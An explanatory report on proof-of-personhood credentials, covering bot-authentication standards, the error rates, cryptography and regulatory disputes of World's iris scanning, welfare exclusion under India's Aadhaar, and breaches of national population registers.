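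With the third improvement, sites would no longer need a token issuer. Until then, someone also has to decide which issuers belong on the trusted list and how quickly to remove one that approves bots. All three improvements depend almost entirely on changes to wallets, so websites could keep any gate they had already installed.

### A separate lane for declared AI agents

Operators of search engines, archives and some AI agents have no reason to pass their bots off as human, and would willingly identify them if websites then let them in. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a standard in which a bot signs each request with a key that its operator has published in a directory. The site can then check who runs the bot and decide whether to admit it. The group, which isn't trying to identify human users, adopted its first draft in 2026.

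Rescorla and Barnes worry that sites could use these names to discriminate against particular bots. In their alternative, an operator would first get an anchor's approval, for example by showing that it is a registered company or paying $100. The bot would then prove only that the anchor had approved it. A site could limit how much each bot downloads but couldn't block a particular bot. If registration were cheap, an operator could collect many credentials, and PACT has the same weakness with people.

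A person's own AI assistant doesn't fit neatly into either lane. Under PACT, it could carry its user's credentials, and the user would lose access if it misbehaved. In the Clear Human Web, it would spend its user's tokens, and the site couldn't tell it from the user. Someone running fake personas would not declare them as AI.

| System | What it attests | Does it limit each person to one account? | Status in December 2026 |
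|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Identity Wallet | Legal identity, or selected details from official documents | No, because people can create several pseudonyms at one service | Due by 24 December; three states had delivered by mid-September; the Commission's model app leaves zero-knowledge proofs off |
| EU age-verification app | That the holder is above a certain age | No | Specification published; the Commission has urged states to offer the app by the end of 2026 |
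| Private Access Tokens | A genuine Apple device | No, but it limits the tokens each device receives | In use since 2022 |
| PACT | That an organisation the site trusts has vouched for the user | No, because one person can have several accounts that qualify | Early design, with draft protocols |
| Clear Human Web | That someone with an EU national ID vouches for the visitor | Not yet, because its limit applies to visits | Proposal; needs working wallets and a registered issuer |
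| Web Bot Auth | Which operator runs a declared bot | Not applicable | Draft standard |

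## Biometric enrolment and the record of World's iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, already limits each person to one credential that doesn't contain their name, which Europe's wallets and the browser companies don't do. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the project, and the company Tools for Humanity builds its technology. To enforce the limit, World scans each newcomer's irises, the coloured rings around the pupils, and compares them with those of everyone who enrolled earlier. This works only if the comparison is almost never wrong.

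### How errors grow with enrolment

Two scans of the same eye always differ a little, so an issuer that uses biometrics can't detect repeat enrolments by checking for identical records, as a tax office can with tax numbers. It has to look for close matches and decide how close is close enough. If a newcomer's eye happens to resemble that of someone already enrolled, the issuer may turn away an honest person, an error called a false match. If the issuer fails to recognise someone who has already enrolled, an error called a false non-match, that person can get a second credential.

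False matches become more common as a system grows. Let f be the chance that scans of two different people match, and N the number of people on file. A newcomer goes through N comparisons, each with a chance f of going wrong, so the expected number of false matches is N × f. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Nf)

With a billion people on file and an error rate of one in a billion, N × f is 1, and the formula shows that the issuer would wrongly flag 63% of newcomers. At one in a trillion, it would flag about 0.1% of them. Even at that lower rate, enrolling a billion people would produce about 500,000 false matches, because comparing everyone with everyone else takes about N²/2, or 500 million billion, comparisons.

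False non-matches don't grow in this way, because a cheat only has to get past one record, their own. An issuer can therefore tighten its threshold as its database grows, accepting a few more cheats to get fewer false matches. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, a page on the University of Cambridge's website, makes this point against people who multiply a quoted error rate by the size of the database. For irises, a tiny adjustment is supposed to be enough even for a whole country. The formula still holds for whatever f the new threshold gives, so the important figure is the number of cheats who get through at that setting.

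World DAO's *Biometrics*, a chapter of World's white paper, illustrates the trade-off with three sets of error rates. In the most cautious set, one eye has a false match rate of one in a million and a false non-match rate of 0.5%. If a match on either eye counts, the false match rate doubles, and with a million people on file the issuer would turn away 86% of newcomers. If both eyes have to match, and errors in one eye are independent of errors in the other, the false match rate falls to one in a trillion, but about 1% of returning cheats would get a second credential. World concludes that only the both-eyes rule can work for billions of people. Under that rule, though, a cheat needs to spoil the scan of only one eye to get a second credential.

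### Who measured the error rates

The largest published count comes from John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who invented the method most iris systems use. In *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005), he compared 632,500 images from a border-crossing programme in the Middle East with one another. With reasonable thresholds, the false match rate was below one in 200 billion.

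Independent tests have given worse results. In 2018 NIST tested 46 algorithms from 13 developers on about 700,000 images collected in the field. With 160,000 people enrolled, the best algorithm missed 1 in 150 of them, at a setting that wrongly matched 1 in 1,000 people who weren't enrolled. NIST's current test, *IREX 10*, has 500,000 people enrolled and allows one wrong match per hundred searches, so it is still far from the scale of a billion people. Algorithms tend to miss people who blink, move or look away. These problems usually affect both eyes at once, so scanning the second eye helps only moderately.

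World's test covered 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people and classified every pair correctly. But 303 people have only 606 eyes, or about 183,000 pairs of different eyes, so the test compared the same eyes many times. Even 2.5 million independent comparisons without an error would show only that the false match rate is probably below one in 800,000. World claims one in 40 trillion, which it can only have reached by extrapolating from how far apart the scores were. It accepts that it needs a larger and more diverse dataset. A second test, in World's *IRIS Performance Card*, used 98 people, most of them paid participants, who had no reason to cheat.

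Aadhaar, India's national ID, uses ten fingerprints and both irises. Its operator, the Unique Identification Authority of India, reported in 2012 that, with 84 million people on file, the system wrongly flagged 0.057% of newcomers as duplicates and missed 0.035% of actual duplicates. These figures cover enrolment, not the later checks at welfare counters, where worn fingerprints often fail to match.

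| Source of the figure | Who produced it | False match rate per comparison | Newcomers wrongly flagged with a billion people on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border-crossing irises, 2005 | The method's inventor | Below 1 in 200 billion | Below 0.5% |
| Best iris algorithm at NIST, 2018 | An independent tester | About 1 in 160 million | 99.8% |
| Aadhaar, fingerprints and irises, 2012 | The system's operator | About 1 in 150 billion | 0.7% |
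| World's claim | The system's developer | 1 in 40 trillion | 0.0025% |

The last column assumes an unchanged threshold, but any real operator would tighten it. The column mainly shows how much stricter NIST's best algorithm would have to be, and at that stricter threshold the algorithm would miss more than 1 duplicate in 150.

An anonymous system also has more trouble correcting its mistakes. India can send a flagged applicant to an official, who compares names and photographs. World deliberately keeps neither, so it can't easily tell a new applicant whose iris scan happens to match someone else's from a person trying to enrol twice. For the same reason, its millions of enrolments don't show its true error rate.

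### What the Orb does

People enrol at an Orb, a camera about the size of a football. The Bavarian data protection regulator, BayLDA (2025), inspected the system and described how it works.

1. Ana installs World's app, and her phone creates a private key and a public key.
2. She stands in front of an Orb. Its software checks that she is a live person and isn't wearing a contact lens with a false iris pattern.
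3. The Orb photographs her eyes and turns the texture of each iris into a string of bits, an iris code. A mask marks any bits that eyelashes hide.
4. World's system compares her codes with all the earlier ones. Codes from different eyes disagree on nearly half their bits, while codes from the same eye usually disagree on less than 30%.
5. If nothing matches, World adds her public key to a list on a blockchain.

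From then on, her phone can give any service a zero-knowledge proof that she is on the list. This works much like the tax office example from the 2024 proposal, with her iris in place of a tax number. The service never receives anything derived from her iris.

BayLDA found only the public key on the blockchain, with the iris codes held in a separate database. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) instead says that World stores an identifier made from the scan there.

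The Orb used to send some photographs to World, with the user's permission, for research and so that people wouldn't need another scan if the software changed. Under Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026), the Orb now encrypts the images, sends them to the user's phone and then deletes them. Trail of Bits, a security firm that Tools for Humanity hired, found that the Orb's software collected little personal information and handled the iris code safely, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin security audit shows safe biometrics handling, limited data collection*.

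### How World splits the iris codes

A blind signature can't protect the iris code, because the issuer has to compare it with the other codes. Until May 2024 World kept the codes as plain text in a database. It now uses secure multiparty computation, in which several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read.

Each value in the code becomes several numbers, called shares, that look random on their own. For example, the value 1 could become 40,000, 20,000 and 5,537. They add up to 65,537, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 65,536. Anyone who is missing one of the three numbers learns nothing about the value.

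Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, found a fast way to compare codes in this form. They write each visible bit as 1 or −1, and each bit hidden by an eyelash as 0. The computers multiply the two codes position by position and add up the results, so each agreement adds 1 and each disagreement subtracts 1. If 10,000 positions are visible and the cut-off is 38% disagreement, any total above 2,400 counts as a match. The computers do all this on shares and reveal only whether the codes match.

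With three parties each using eight powerful graphics chips, the system made 4.29 billion comparisons a second. Checking one newcomer against 18 million people requires about 1.1 billion comparisons, because the system tries both eyes at 31 slightly different rotations. At that speed, the check takes about a quarter of a second.

The scheme is secure only if most of the parties are honest, because any two of the three could pool their shares and rebuild everyone's code. In the 2024 version, the companies contracted to handle the shares were World's own German subsidiary and Tools for Humanity. World cited a contractual penalty as protection against the two combining their shares. This protection was weak because the companies were closely linked and could have agreed to waive the penalty.

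The current arrangement is much better because neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the project, runs any of the computers. According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, the operators are the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean university KAIST and a research centre at Berkeley.

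### Take-up and the 2026 extensions

By July 2026 World had verified more than 18 million people, who had used their credentials more than 475 million times, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). That is an average of about 26 uses each, so many holders probably do more than collect the cryptocurrency. But World's white paper describes plans for a billion people or more, and World has verified less than 2% of that number. At the current size, even a false match rate of one in a trillion, far worse than World claims, would have produced only about 160 false matches.

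In October 2026 World announced that Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital and VanEck, were adopting its technology. Jeff John Roberts reports in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), a Fortune newsletter, that people on a Zoom call can show a blue badge once their phone camera has checked them against the Orb's record. The financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff.

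Roberts writes that the badge signals that people are who they claim to be. World's credential contains no name, so by itself it can show only that the Orb once scanned the person holding the phone. A scammer with a genuine World ID could pose as the finance director on a call unless the company linked each badge to a staff record. The face check would be more useful against people who buy someone else's World account.

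World is also raising money to extend its credentials to AI agents. An agent could then prove that a real person is behind it, much as Adler and colleagues proposed, but the proof would not show what the person had told it to do.

### Objections to payment and consent

World has paid people in its own cryptocurrency to enrol. Regulators in several countries have objected that people who need the money can't consent freely, or that World scanned people who couldn't legally consent at all, and better cryptography wouldn't resolve either objection.

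Kenya's government suspended World's iris scans in August 2023. In May 2025 the High Court ruled that World had collected biometric data unlawfully, without properly assessing the risks and with consent induced by offers of cryptocurrency. The court gave World seven days to delete the data under the supervision of the data protection commissioner.

In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority barred Tools for Humanity from paying people for iris scans, because payment could interfere with free consent. It kept the ban in place after the company appealed.

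In March 2024 the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, ordered World to stop collecting data after complaints that it had scanned minors. A court upheld the order, according to JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024). World then made a binding promise to stay out of Spain until the end of the year or Bavaria's final decision.

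Portugal's regulator suspended World in 2024 over similar complaints. World quietly resumed scanning there in 2025, according to DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*.

In September 2024, South Korean authorities fined World 1.1 billion won (about $800,000) for illegally collecting and transferring the iris data of 30,000 people, BlockTempo reported.

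**Indonesia.** In May 2025 the government suspended World's services after reports of suspicious activity, saying that the local operator lacked the required registration.

**The Philippines.** In July 2025 World faced a possible cease-and-desist order, according to Biometric Update.

World replies that enrolment is voluntary and that users must confirm they are at least 18. In 2024 it began asking for the same confirmation when people booked an appointment, but a user's own word is poor evidence of age at either stage. For a planned return to Spain in 2026, World offered subscriptions and other benefits instead of cryptocurrency. These would probably attract fewer people in urgent need of cash, but they are still a form of payment. Orbs in offices raise a similar problem, because employees may find it hard to refuse a scan that their employer wants.

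### Objections to the stored iris data

In December 2024 BayLDA announced its decision, the most detailed examination of the system by any regulator. It applied the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and made three main findings.

It reprimanded World for storing iris codes in plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. World had argued that its safeguards were well above industry standards and that a thief couldn't link a stolen code to a person.

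BayLDA also found that World lacked valid consent to keep people's codes and compare them with those of every later newcomer. When people enrolled, World asked permission only to compare their code with the existing ones. It relied on its "legitimate interest" in preventing fraud for the later comparisons, and argued that depending on consent for these would defeat the purpose of the system. BayLDA ordered it to obtain explicit consent for them too, and to delete the codes and shares collected without it.

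Finally, BayLDA ordered World to let people have their data erased. World said that it had already let users erase their codes, and that this made the system significantly less useful. Erasure does weaken the system, because someone who erases their code could enrol again as a new person. World could cancel the old credential at the same time, so that nobody held two valid ones, but the holder would still escape old bans because the new credential would produce new nullifiers.

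World's broader defence is that iris codes aren't personal data. It doesn't link them to names, it uses them to check that someone is *a* person rather than a particular person, and it says that no single party can now reassemble the shares. It also told BayLDA that outsiders couldn't recreate anyone's code because they had neither a suitable camera nor its private algorithm. This last argument is weaker now that World has published a version of its iris software and the design of the Orb. The argument about shares is stronger, but even a split database has to reveal whether an eye is already enrolled to prevent people from enrolling twice.

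World appealed to a court in Ansbach and can keep operating in the meantime. Most of the orders take effect only once the decision is final. The penalty for ignoring one of the main orders is just €50,000, though BayLDA reserved the right to impose fines as well. According to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator*, the chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity says the ruling concerns methods that World has abandoned. This is true of the plain-text database, but the findings on consent and erasure also cover the shares. BayLDA left a detailed technical assessment of the split system to a separate case.

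In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told the AEPD that it would reopen in Barcelona the following month, and that its new system neither transferred nor stored sensitive data. The AEPD (2026) replied with a formal warning, which is not a finding that World broke the law. It said that the iris code still appeared to be biometric data, because its whole purpose is to establish that someone is unique. It also doubted that people fully control the images on their phones, since the images can be reached only through World's app. World postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

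The AEPD also wants Tools for Humanity to show that no less intrusive method, including one without biometrics, would work as well. That will be hard in Spain, where nearly every adult has a national identity card that could support a personhood credential. World's case is stronger in places where many people have no identity documents, though a court in Kenya ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there.

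## Who is shut out of national ID systems

Roughly 850 million people have no official ID, by the World Bank's count, and this is the World project's best argument for scanning irises. Many others have a document but fail the checks that go with it. The best evidence on both problems comes from India, where about 1.2 billion people have an Aadhaar number and the government requires it for food rations, pensions and paid public work.

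### A randomised trial of fingerprint checks

India's ration shops supply subsidised food to about 800 million people, and dealers have long stolen some of it. In Jharkhand, a poor eastern state, as much as 80–85% of the grain went missing in the early 2000s. By early 2017 the loss had fallen to about 20%.

In 2016 the state began installing fingerprint readers in its ration shops. Each household had to link its ration card to an Aadhaar number, and a member had to scan a finger at every purchase. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) describes an experiment in 132 sub-districts. The economists worked with the state to choose at random which sub-districts got the readers first, and in early 2017 they compared the 87 that had them with the 45 that did not. Their sample represents 15.1 million people.

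The readers did not reduce theft, but they increased the share of people who got no ration by 2.4%, or about 360,000 people if that held across the whole population studied. Most of the losses fell on households that had not linked their cards. Recipients also made more wasted trips to the shop.

A fingerprint check catches someone who claims a ration in another person's name, but that was rare in Jharkhand, where at most 3% of ration cards were fake. Dealers usually stole by giving genuine customers less than the full ration or by recording sales that never took place. The check could not prevent the first method, because a customer could scan a finger and still receive 18 kilos of rice instead of 20. It could have exposed the second, but the state kept sending each shop the same amount of grain whatever the fingerprint readers recorded.

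### Cancelled cards and reclaimed grain

In March 2017 Jharkhand's top civil servant announced that any ration card without an Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. The state later listed the cancellation of "fake" cards among its achievements. The Wire reported that Muralidharan and colleagues checked a sample of 213 cancelled cards and found that only 26 were fake. The state gave several totals for the cards it cancelled, the lowest being 300,000. If the sample is representative, more than 260,000 of those 300,000 cards belonged to genuine households. Unlinked cards tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste families, and nobody told them why their cards had stopped working.

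Khera (2017), in *Impact of Aadhaar in Welfare Programmes*, argues that much of what the Indian government counts as savings comes from denying people benefits they are legally entitled to. Online services could make a similar mistake. If a forum lost 12% of its accounts after requiring personhood credentials, it might report them all as bots, even though the figure would include real people who could not get a credential.

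In July 2017 Jharkhand finally began to use the readers' records, in a reform it called reconciliation. Suppose a shop needs 100 sacks a month and its records show that it handed out only 70. It should have 30 left, so the state sends 70 the next month. But if the dealer has already sold the other 30, the customers have to share 70.

The state applied the rule to everything that had built up since each shop got its reader, which in some places was 11 months earlier. On paper, the average shop in the areas with the oldest readers held more than 7.7 tonnes of undistributed grain, roughly a month's supply. Many dealers no longer had it, and some told their customers that no grain had arrived. In those areas, 1.6 million more people than usual, or 13% of recipients, got nothing that month. After complaints from dealers and customers, the state suspended the policy within four months and brought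 it back in August 2018.

Economists disagree about whether the reform achieved anything, in two articles both titled *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, whose earlier study of the readers in Jharkhand concluded that they caused "pain without gain", call reconciliation a fiasco that recovered some previously stolen grain, half of it at the expense of recipients. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar reply that theft did fall. Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so they could not compare areas with and without it and compared goods instead. Deliveries of grain fell sharply in July, but deliveries of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, did not.

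In the first month, 66% of the grain the state held back would otherwise have been stolen, and 34% would have gone to recipients as rations. Over the four months the split was about even. Muralidharan and colleagues also estimate that if every shop had started with a clean slate, theft would have fallen without significant harm to recipients. Drèze and colleagues call this estimate very speculative. It has firmer support than that, because it uses differences in old stocks that arose from the random order of the roll-out, but nobody has tested the clean-slate version in Jharkhand. Neither side disputes that the reforms harmed genuine recipients. Between 1.5 and 2 million of them lost their benefits at some point during the reforms.

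### Why the surveys give different figures

*State of Aadhaar* (Totapally, Sonderegger and colleagues, 2019), written for the consultancy Dalberg, is the largest household study of Aadhaar. Interviewers gave a short questionnaire to 147,868 households across India and a longer one to 19,209 people in 16 states and one territory. Omidyar Network India, which invests in digital identity, funded the study.

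Most of the survey results favour Aadhaar. Nearly half of respondents had used it to get a service, such as a bank account or a pension, for the first time, and for 8% it was their first ID of any kind. But 2.5% said a problem with Aadhaar had kept them out of a major welfare scheme, and 0.8% had lost a benefit they used to receive. More than 3% had lost a benefit because of problems unrelated to Aadhaar.

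In a much smaller study in June 2017, Drèze, Khera, their colleagues and student volunteers surveyed 890 randomly chosen households in 32 Jharkhand villages. Early results suggested that the biometric system had left out 10–15% of people, many of them among the most vulnerable, according to The Wire (2017).

| Evidence | People covered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial, early 2017 | Ration recipients in Jharkhand | Extra people who got no ration because of the readers | 2.4% |
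| First month of reconciliation, July 2017 | Recipients in the areas that got readers first | Extra people who got no ration | 13% |
| Village survey, June 2017 | 890 households in Jharkhand | People left out of the biometric system | 10–15% |
| National survey, 2019 | Ration users in 16 states and one territory | People whose fingerprint failed and who got no ration on their last attempt | 1.5% |
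| National survey, 2019 | Adults in the same places | People who say Aadhaar kept them out of a welfare scheme | 2.5% |

The figures are more consistent than they look because they measure different things. The village survey counted everyone the new system had missed, in a state that was still introducing it. The trial counted only the additional losses caused by the readers. The national survey came two years later and included states with better-run ration shops, as well as people who never claim welfare.

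The national survey also depended on people knowing why they had not received a benefit. About 19% of pensioners had not received their last payment when they expected it. Only 0.5% blamed Aadhaar and 5.7% gave another reason, so most of those affected did not know why. Some people who missed out did not count it as a denial. Prashant, a driver in Bangalore, went without rations for two months because of a delay in linking his card, and did not think it worth complaining about. The true share of people who lost a benefit because of Aadhaar is therefore probably higher than 2.5%, though the survey cannot show by how much. The 2.5% could also be too high, because the interviewers did not check whether people were eligible for the benefits they said they had lost.

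Dalberg added the short questionnaire to an existing commercial panel of households. *Missing the Poor, Big Time*, a 2021 paper by Anmol Somanchi, who works with Drèze and Khera, criticises that panel. The panel's weaknesses affect the count of people without Aadhaar more than the figures on lost benefits, which came from the longer interviews.

An earlier survey of three states by the research firm IDinsight suggested that Aadhaar problems had cost almost 2 million people their rations, according to Moneylife's *20 lakh people from 3 states denied ration due to #Aadhaar*. Yet the Center for Global Development, a think tank, noted that 87% of people in the same survey supported making Aadhaar compulsory for benefits. Majority support is poor evidence that a system is safe for the minority who lose benefits because of it.

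### Uganda and Kenya

Up to a third of Ugandan adults have no national ID card, according to *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), a report by New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. People need the card to use public and private health care, claim benefits, vote, open a bank account or buy a SIM card. The centre and two Ugandan groups spent seven months interviewing health workers, officials and people without cards. They found that the system harmed women and older people most, including people who should have received a cash grant for the elderly. The interviews can show how lacking a card keeps someone out of a clinic, but not how often this happens.

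Uganda's ID authority told the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) that it was "deeply saddened" by people's difficulties. The government had also planned to require the card for COVID-19 vaccines, until the two Ugandan groups sued.

In Kenya, some people have trouble proving that they are entitled to a card. The country's Nubians, descended from Sudanese soldiers whom the British brought there, have long had to appear before vetting committees to get the ID that most Kenyans receive routinely. The Nubian Rights Forum and two human rights bodies challenged a new biometric register, and in January 2020 the High Court accepted that people without papers or readable biometrics might be left out. The judges did not consider this reason enough to strike the register down, and let the government continue if it first adopted proper regulations. In October 2021 the court found the roll-out of the register's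 new cards unlawful because the government had not assessed the risks to people's data.

### No papers to enrol with

A personhood credential that relies on a national ID shuts out everyone who doesn't have that ID. In India in 2019, about 102 million people, or 8% of the population, had no national ID. Around 75 million of them were children, and most of the adults lived in two north-eastern states, Assam and Meghalaya, where disputes over who is a legal resident had slowed enrolment.

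About 95% of adults without an Aadhaar number wanted one, and a third of these had tried and failed to get it. Marginalised people were the most likely to lack a number. Some 30% of homeless people had none, as did 27% of people who identified as third gender, a legal category in India that includes many trans people. Homeless people usually can't show the proof of residence needed to get official documents, according to ID Tech Wire's *Report Finds Aadhaar Excludes Homeless, Transgender Citizens*.

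Ankita, a trans woman in Bangalore, tried to get an Aadhaar card four times in four years, and staff turned her away each time. With a card, she told the researchers, "I will be able to say that I am also a human being." She would also have been unable to get a proof-of-personhood credential built on Aadhaar.

### Biometrics that fail

Some people have the required documents but no usable biometrics. One blind man in Jharkhand, known as Surdas, went from one enrolment centre to another because staff could not scan his eyes. His pension stopped in 2015 and his rations in 2016, and he did not receive his card until June 2017. India has a procedure for such cases, but Khera (2019), in *Aadhaar Failures*, writes that it is often unavailable in practice. A credential built on Aadhaar would also exclude people in Surdas's position, because they would have no Aadhaar number to enrol with.

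A personhood credential would avoid most of the failures that happen after enrolment, because the holder would usually prove their identity to the issuer once and then use a key on their phone. Ration recipients in India have to scan a finger every month, and worn skin, a dropped connection or a power cut can stop them. About 5% of ration users failed the check on their last attempt in 2019, including 1.5% who went home without food. If the 1.5% rate applied to all 800 million people in the scheme, it would affect 12 million people in a single month. Renewal would be the weak point of a personhood credential, because Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire, or holders to show now and then that they are still the person who enrolled. If that check were a yearly fingerprint scan, people would face one chance of failure a year instead of twelve, but manual workers and elderly people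 would still be the most likely to fail it.

Some people cannot travel to an enrolment office. Kapil Paikra has been bedridden since a road accident in 2009, before Aadhaar enrolment began, and he lost his rations because he had no Aadhaar number. "Can I carry his bed to the Aadhaar enrolment centre?" his wife asked Khera, who reports his case in *Aadhaar* (2019). An issuer that requires applicants to appear in person has to send someone to people like Paikra or leave them out.

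### No suitable phone

Personhood credentials would shut out more people than Aadhaar does, because they require a phone, preferably one with a secure chip. Most Indians use Aadhaar by showing a card or a photocopy, and as of 2019, 77% of holders had never tried any of its newer digital features.

Only 39% of adult Aadhaar holders had linked a correct phone number to their ID. A system that reached people only through the number on file would miss more than 500 million adults, though many of them certainly own a phone.

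Sharing a phone causes problems too. When a fingerprint fails, a ration shop is supposed to send a one-time password to the customer's phone. Business Standard's *PDS focus should be on people, not fingerprints* describes a woman in Jharkhand who could not use this fallback because someone else owned the only phone. She would also have to keep a personhood credential on that person's phone. Whoever held the phone could see her accounts, even if the credential were unlinkable and hid them from every website and the government.

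### No way to correct an error

About 4% of Aadhaar holders over 15, or roughly 35 million people, reported a mistake on their card. Of every 100 people with a mistake, 40 had tried to correct it, and eight of those had failed. Corrections often meant a trip to town and a lost day's pay.

A small mistake can stop a benefit. One Jharkhand family listed their five-year-old daughter on the ration card as Sundari, the name they use at home, and on her Aadhaar card under her school name. The ration dealer had known her for years, but he stopped her share because the names did not match.

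A personhood credential could avoid this kind of error. The issuer only needs to know that an ID number is genuine, belongs to the applicant and has not been used before, so a misspelt name or a wrong birth date need not matter. But many issuers would compare names anyway to guard against stolen numbers.

Other errors would be harder to correct than they are now. Suppose someone steals Ana's tax number and enrols with it before she does. When she applies, the tax office finds that the number has been used and turns her away. She can prove that she is the real Ana, but the office can't cancel the thief's credential, for the same reason that it can't cancel a lost one. Until that credential expires, the office must either shut her out or issue a second credential in her name, which breaks the limit of one per person. After that, it can issue the next credential only to her.

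### Whether the fallbacks work

Supporters of personhood credentials propose three main ways to address exclusion. Services can accept several issuers and make the credential optional, and issuers can offer an in-person alternative to any automatic check.

The best evidence for in-person alternatives comes from the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Before the Jharkhand trial, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied biometric smartcards used there to pay pensions and public-works wages, in an experiment covering 158 sub-districts and 19 million people. They found that payments became faster, more predictable and less corrupt. They attribute the contrast with Jharkhand mainly to the two governments' aims. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service and gave officials generous powers to pay people whose fingerprints failed, while Jharkhand wanted to save money and in practice offered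 no such override.

This is encouraging, but the experiment tested the overrides together with other changes, including payment agents in the villages, so it cannot isolate the effect of the overrides. Khera accepts that Andhra Pradesh has a working exemption procedure but reports that 20,000 pensioners there still could not collect their pensions. She writes that elsewhere such procedures exist on paper but officials rarely use them. India's Supreme Court nonetheless relied on the government's assurance that exemption procedures were in place when it upheld compulsory Aadhaar for welfare in 2018.

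Drèze and colleagues show how a fallback can disappear through the case of Olasi, a widow in Jharkhand who could not use the fingerprint reader. Before reconciliation, her dealer could give her rice anyway, because the state would replace it. Afterwards, any rice he gave her without a scan went unrecorded and was deducted from his next delivery. The national survey found that this informal help was common, since about two in three people whose fingerprints failed still got their food. An official who could approve exceptions to a personhood check would have a similar reason to refuse if the issuer's reputation depended on letting in no fakes.

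Exceptions also create openings for fraud. Drèze saw a few Jharkhand dealers pretend that a customer's scan had failed and then keep the ration. A clerk who can enrol people without the usual check can also enrol people who do not exist. An issuer could limit exceptions per office and have someone else review them, which would probably stop a campaigner from collecting thousands of credentials. I know of no trial of such limits for credentials.

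Using several issuers helps people without national ID only if the issuers accept different kinds of proof. A bank and a tax office would both turn away most of these people, and two-thirds of homeless Indians without Aadhaar had no other ID. Vouching or in-person gatherings would reach more of them, but nobody has measured how many. Each extra issuer also raises the number of accounts one person can open.

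Making ID optional is the simplest answer to exclusion, but India's experience with it is discouraging. The 2018 ruling ended compulsory Aadhaar for bank accounts and SIM cards. In 2019, more than half of the people who had used Aadhaar for either said the provider would accept nothing else, even after the ruling. About 65% of people wrongly believed the law still required it. Banks had little reason to keep a second procedure for the few customers who needed one.

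The harm of being shut out depends on what people lose, and being refused an account on a discussion forum does not cause harm comparable to losing food rations. Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger. The state had cancelled her family's ration card. Khera and other activists have compiled a list of 42 hunger deaths since 2017 that they attribute to compulsory Aadhaar, though the list is not proof that each person would otherwise have lived.

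The comparison is less reassuring if the same credential is also required for a benefits website or a public consultation. A service that uses a credential can still offer another way in, though this is easier when collecting opinions than when distributing food. The energy board that limits each credential to one letter could also accept letters by post or at a public meeting, and count them separately. Those letters could be fake too, but delivering a thousand of them by hand takes people, as it did before AI.

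## Breaches and technical failures of national ID systems

People who manage to enrol have to trust the issuer with their information. A personhood credential based on a national ID depends on a population register, on the keys that sign people's documents, and on every office and company with access to either. Governments have had failures in all of these, and some of these failures would damage a credential much more than others.

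### Registers that outsiders can search

In September 2026 someone used a small Danish company's login to search Denmark's population register, the CPR, for ten days and obtained the names, addresses and identity numbers of about 8.8 million people. The total exceeds Denmark's six million residents because the register also keeps people who have died or moved abroad (Martin, 2026, *Data breach at Denmark’s national population register exposes 8.8 million people*). The government confirmed the breach on 5 October. According to Det Centrale Personregister's *Omfattende uautoriseret adgang til borgeres CPR-oplysninger* (2026), the intruder did not get the names and addresses of people who had registered for protection.

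Companies may search Denmark's register only for people they have already identified, but evidently nothing enforced this rule. *'A deeply serious incident'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one company's login was used for well over 14 million searches, and that officials noticed only when they came to bill the company, which pays per search. *Denmark Data Breach Exposes 8.8M People* (Gonzales, 2026) also cites reports of a "123456" password and AI-written attack code.

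A Danish identity number is a date of birth followed by four digits, so anyone can generate plausible ones. Random guesses would have matched a real record about 3% of the time, but roughly 60% of the intruder's searches did. The intruder probably either knew how Denmark assigns the numbers or started from a list.

The register's administrators cut off the company and began monitoring searches. *Bekræfter nyt CPR-læk* (Frølich, 2026) reports that in November the monitoring stopped another intruder, who had reached the records of 11,000 people. Police arrested an 18-year-old over this breach (Euronews, 2026, *Denmark arrests teenager over data breach affecting 11,000 people*), but in late November they still had not identified anyone behind the larger one. The minister responsible, Christina Egelund, told Danes to get used to the number not being private and to prove who they are with MitID,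 the national e-ID. The advice is sensible but comes late for a number that people keep for life and that banks and hospitals use. South Korea has the same problem with its own leaked identity numbers.

In January 2018, a reporter for The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees (about $8) for access to India's Aadhaar data and had a login within ten minutes. She could then look up the name, address, photograph and phone number of anyone whose Aadhaar number she entered. More than a billion people had Aadhaar numbers. The Unique Identification Authority of India denied any breach, saying that someone had misused a search tool meant for handling complaints and that the biometrics were safe. The denial may be literally true, since the reporter used a working login. The authority also filed a police complaint that named her.

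In October 2021, someone posted ID photographs of celebrities and politicians from RENAPER, Argentina's national register, and claimed to hold data on the whole population of about 45 million. The interior ministry admitted that someone had used a health ministry account to look up 19 photographs, but denied that the database had leaked.

Government investigators in Pakistan concluded in March 2024 that staff at offices of NADRA, the national ID authority, had helped to steal the data of 2.7 million people between 2019 and 2023. The investigators recommended action against the officials involved.

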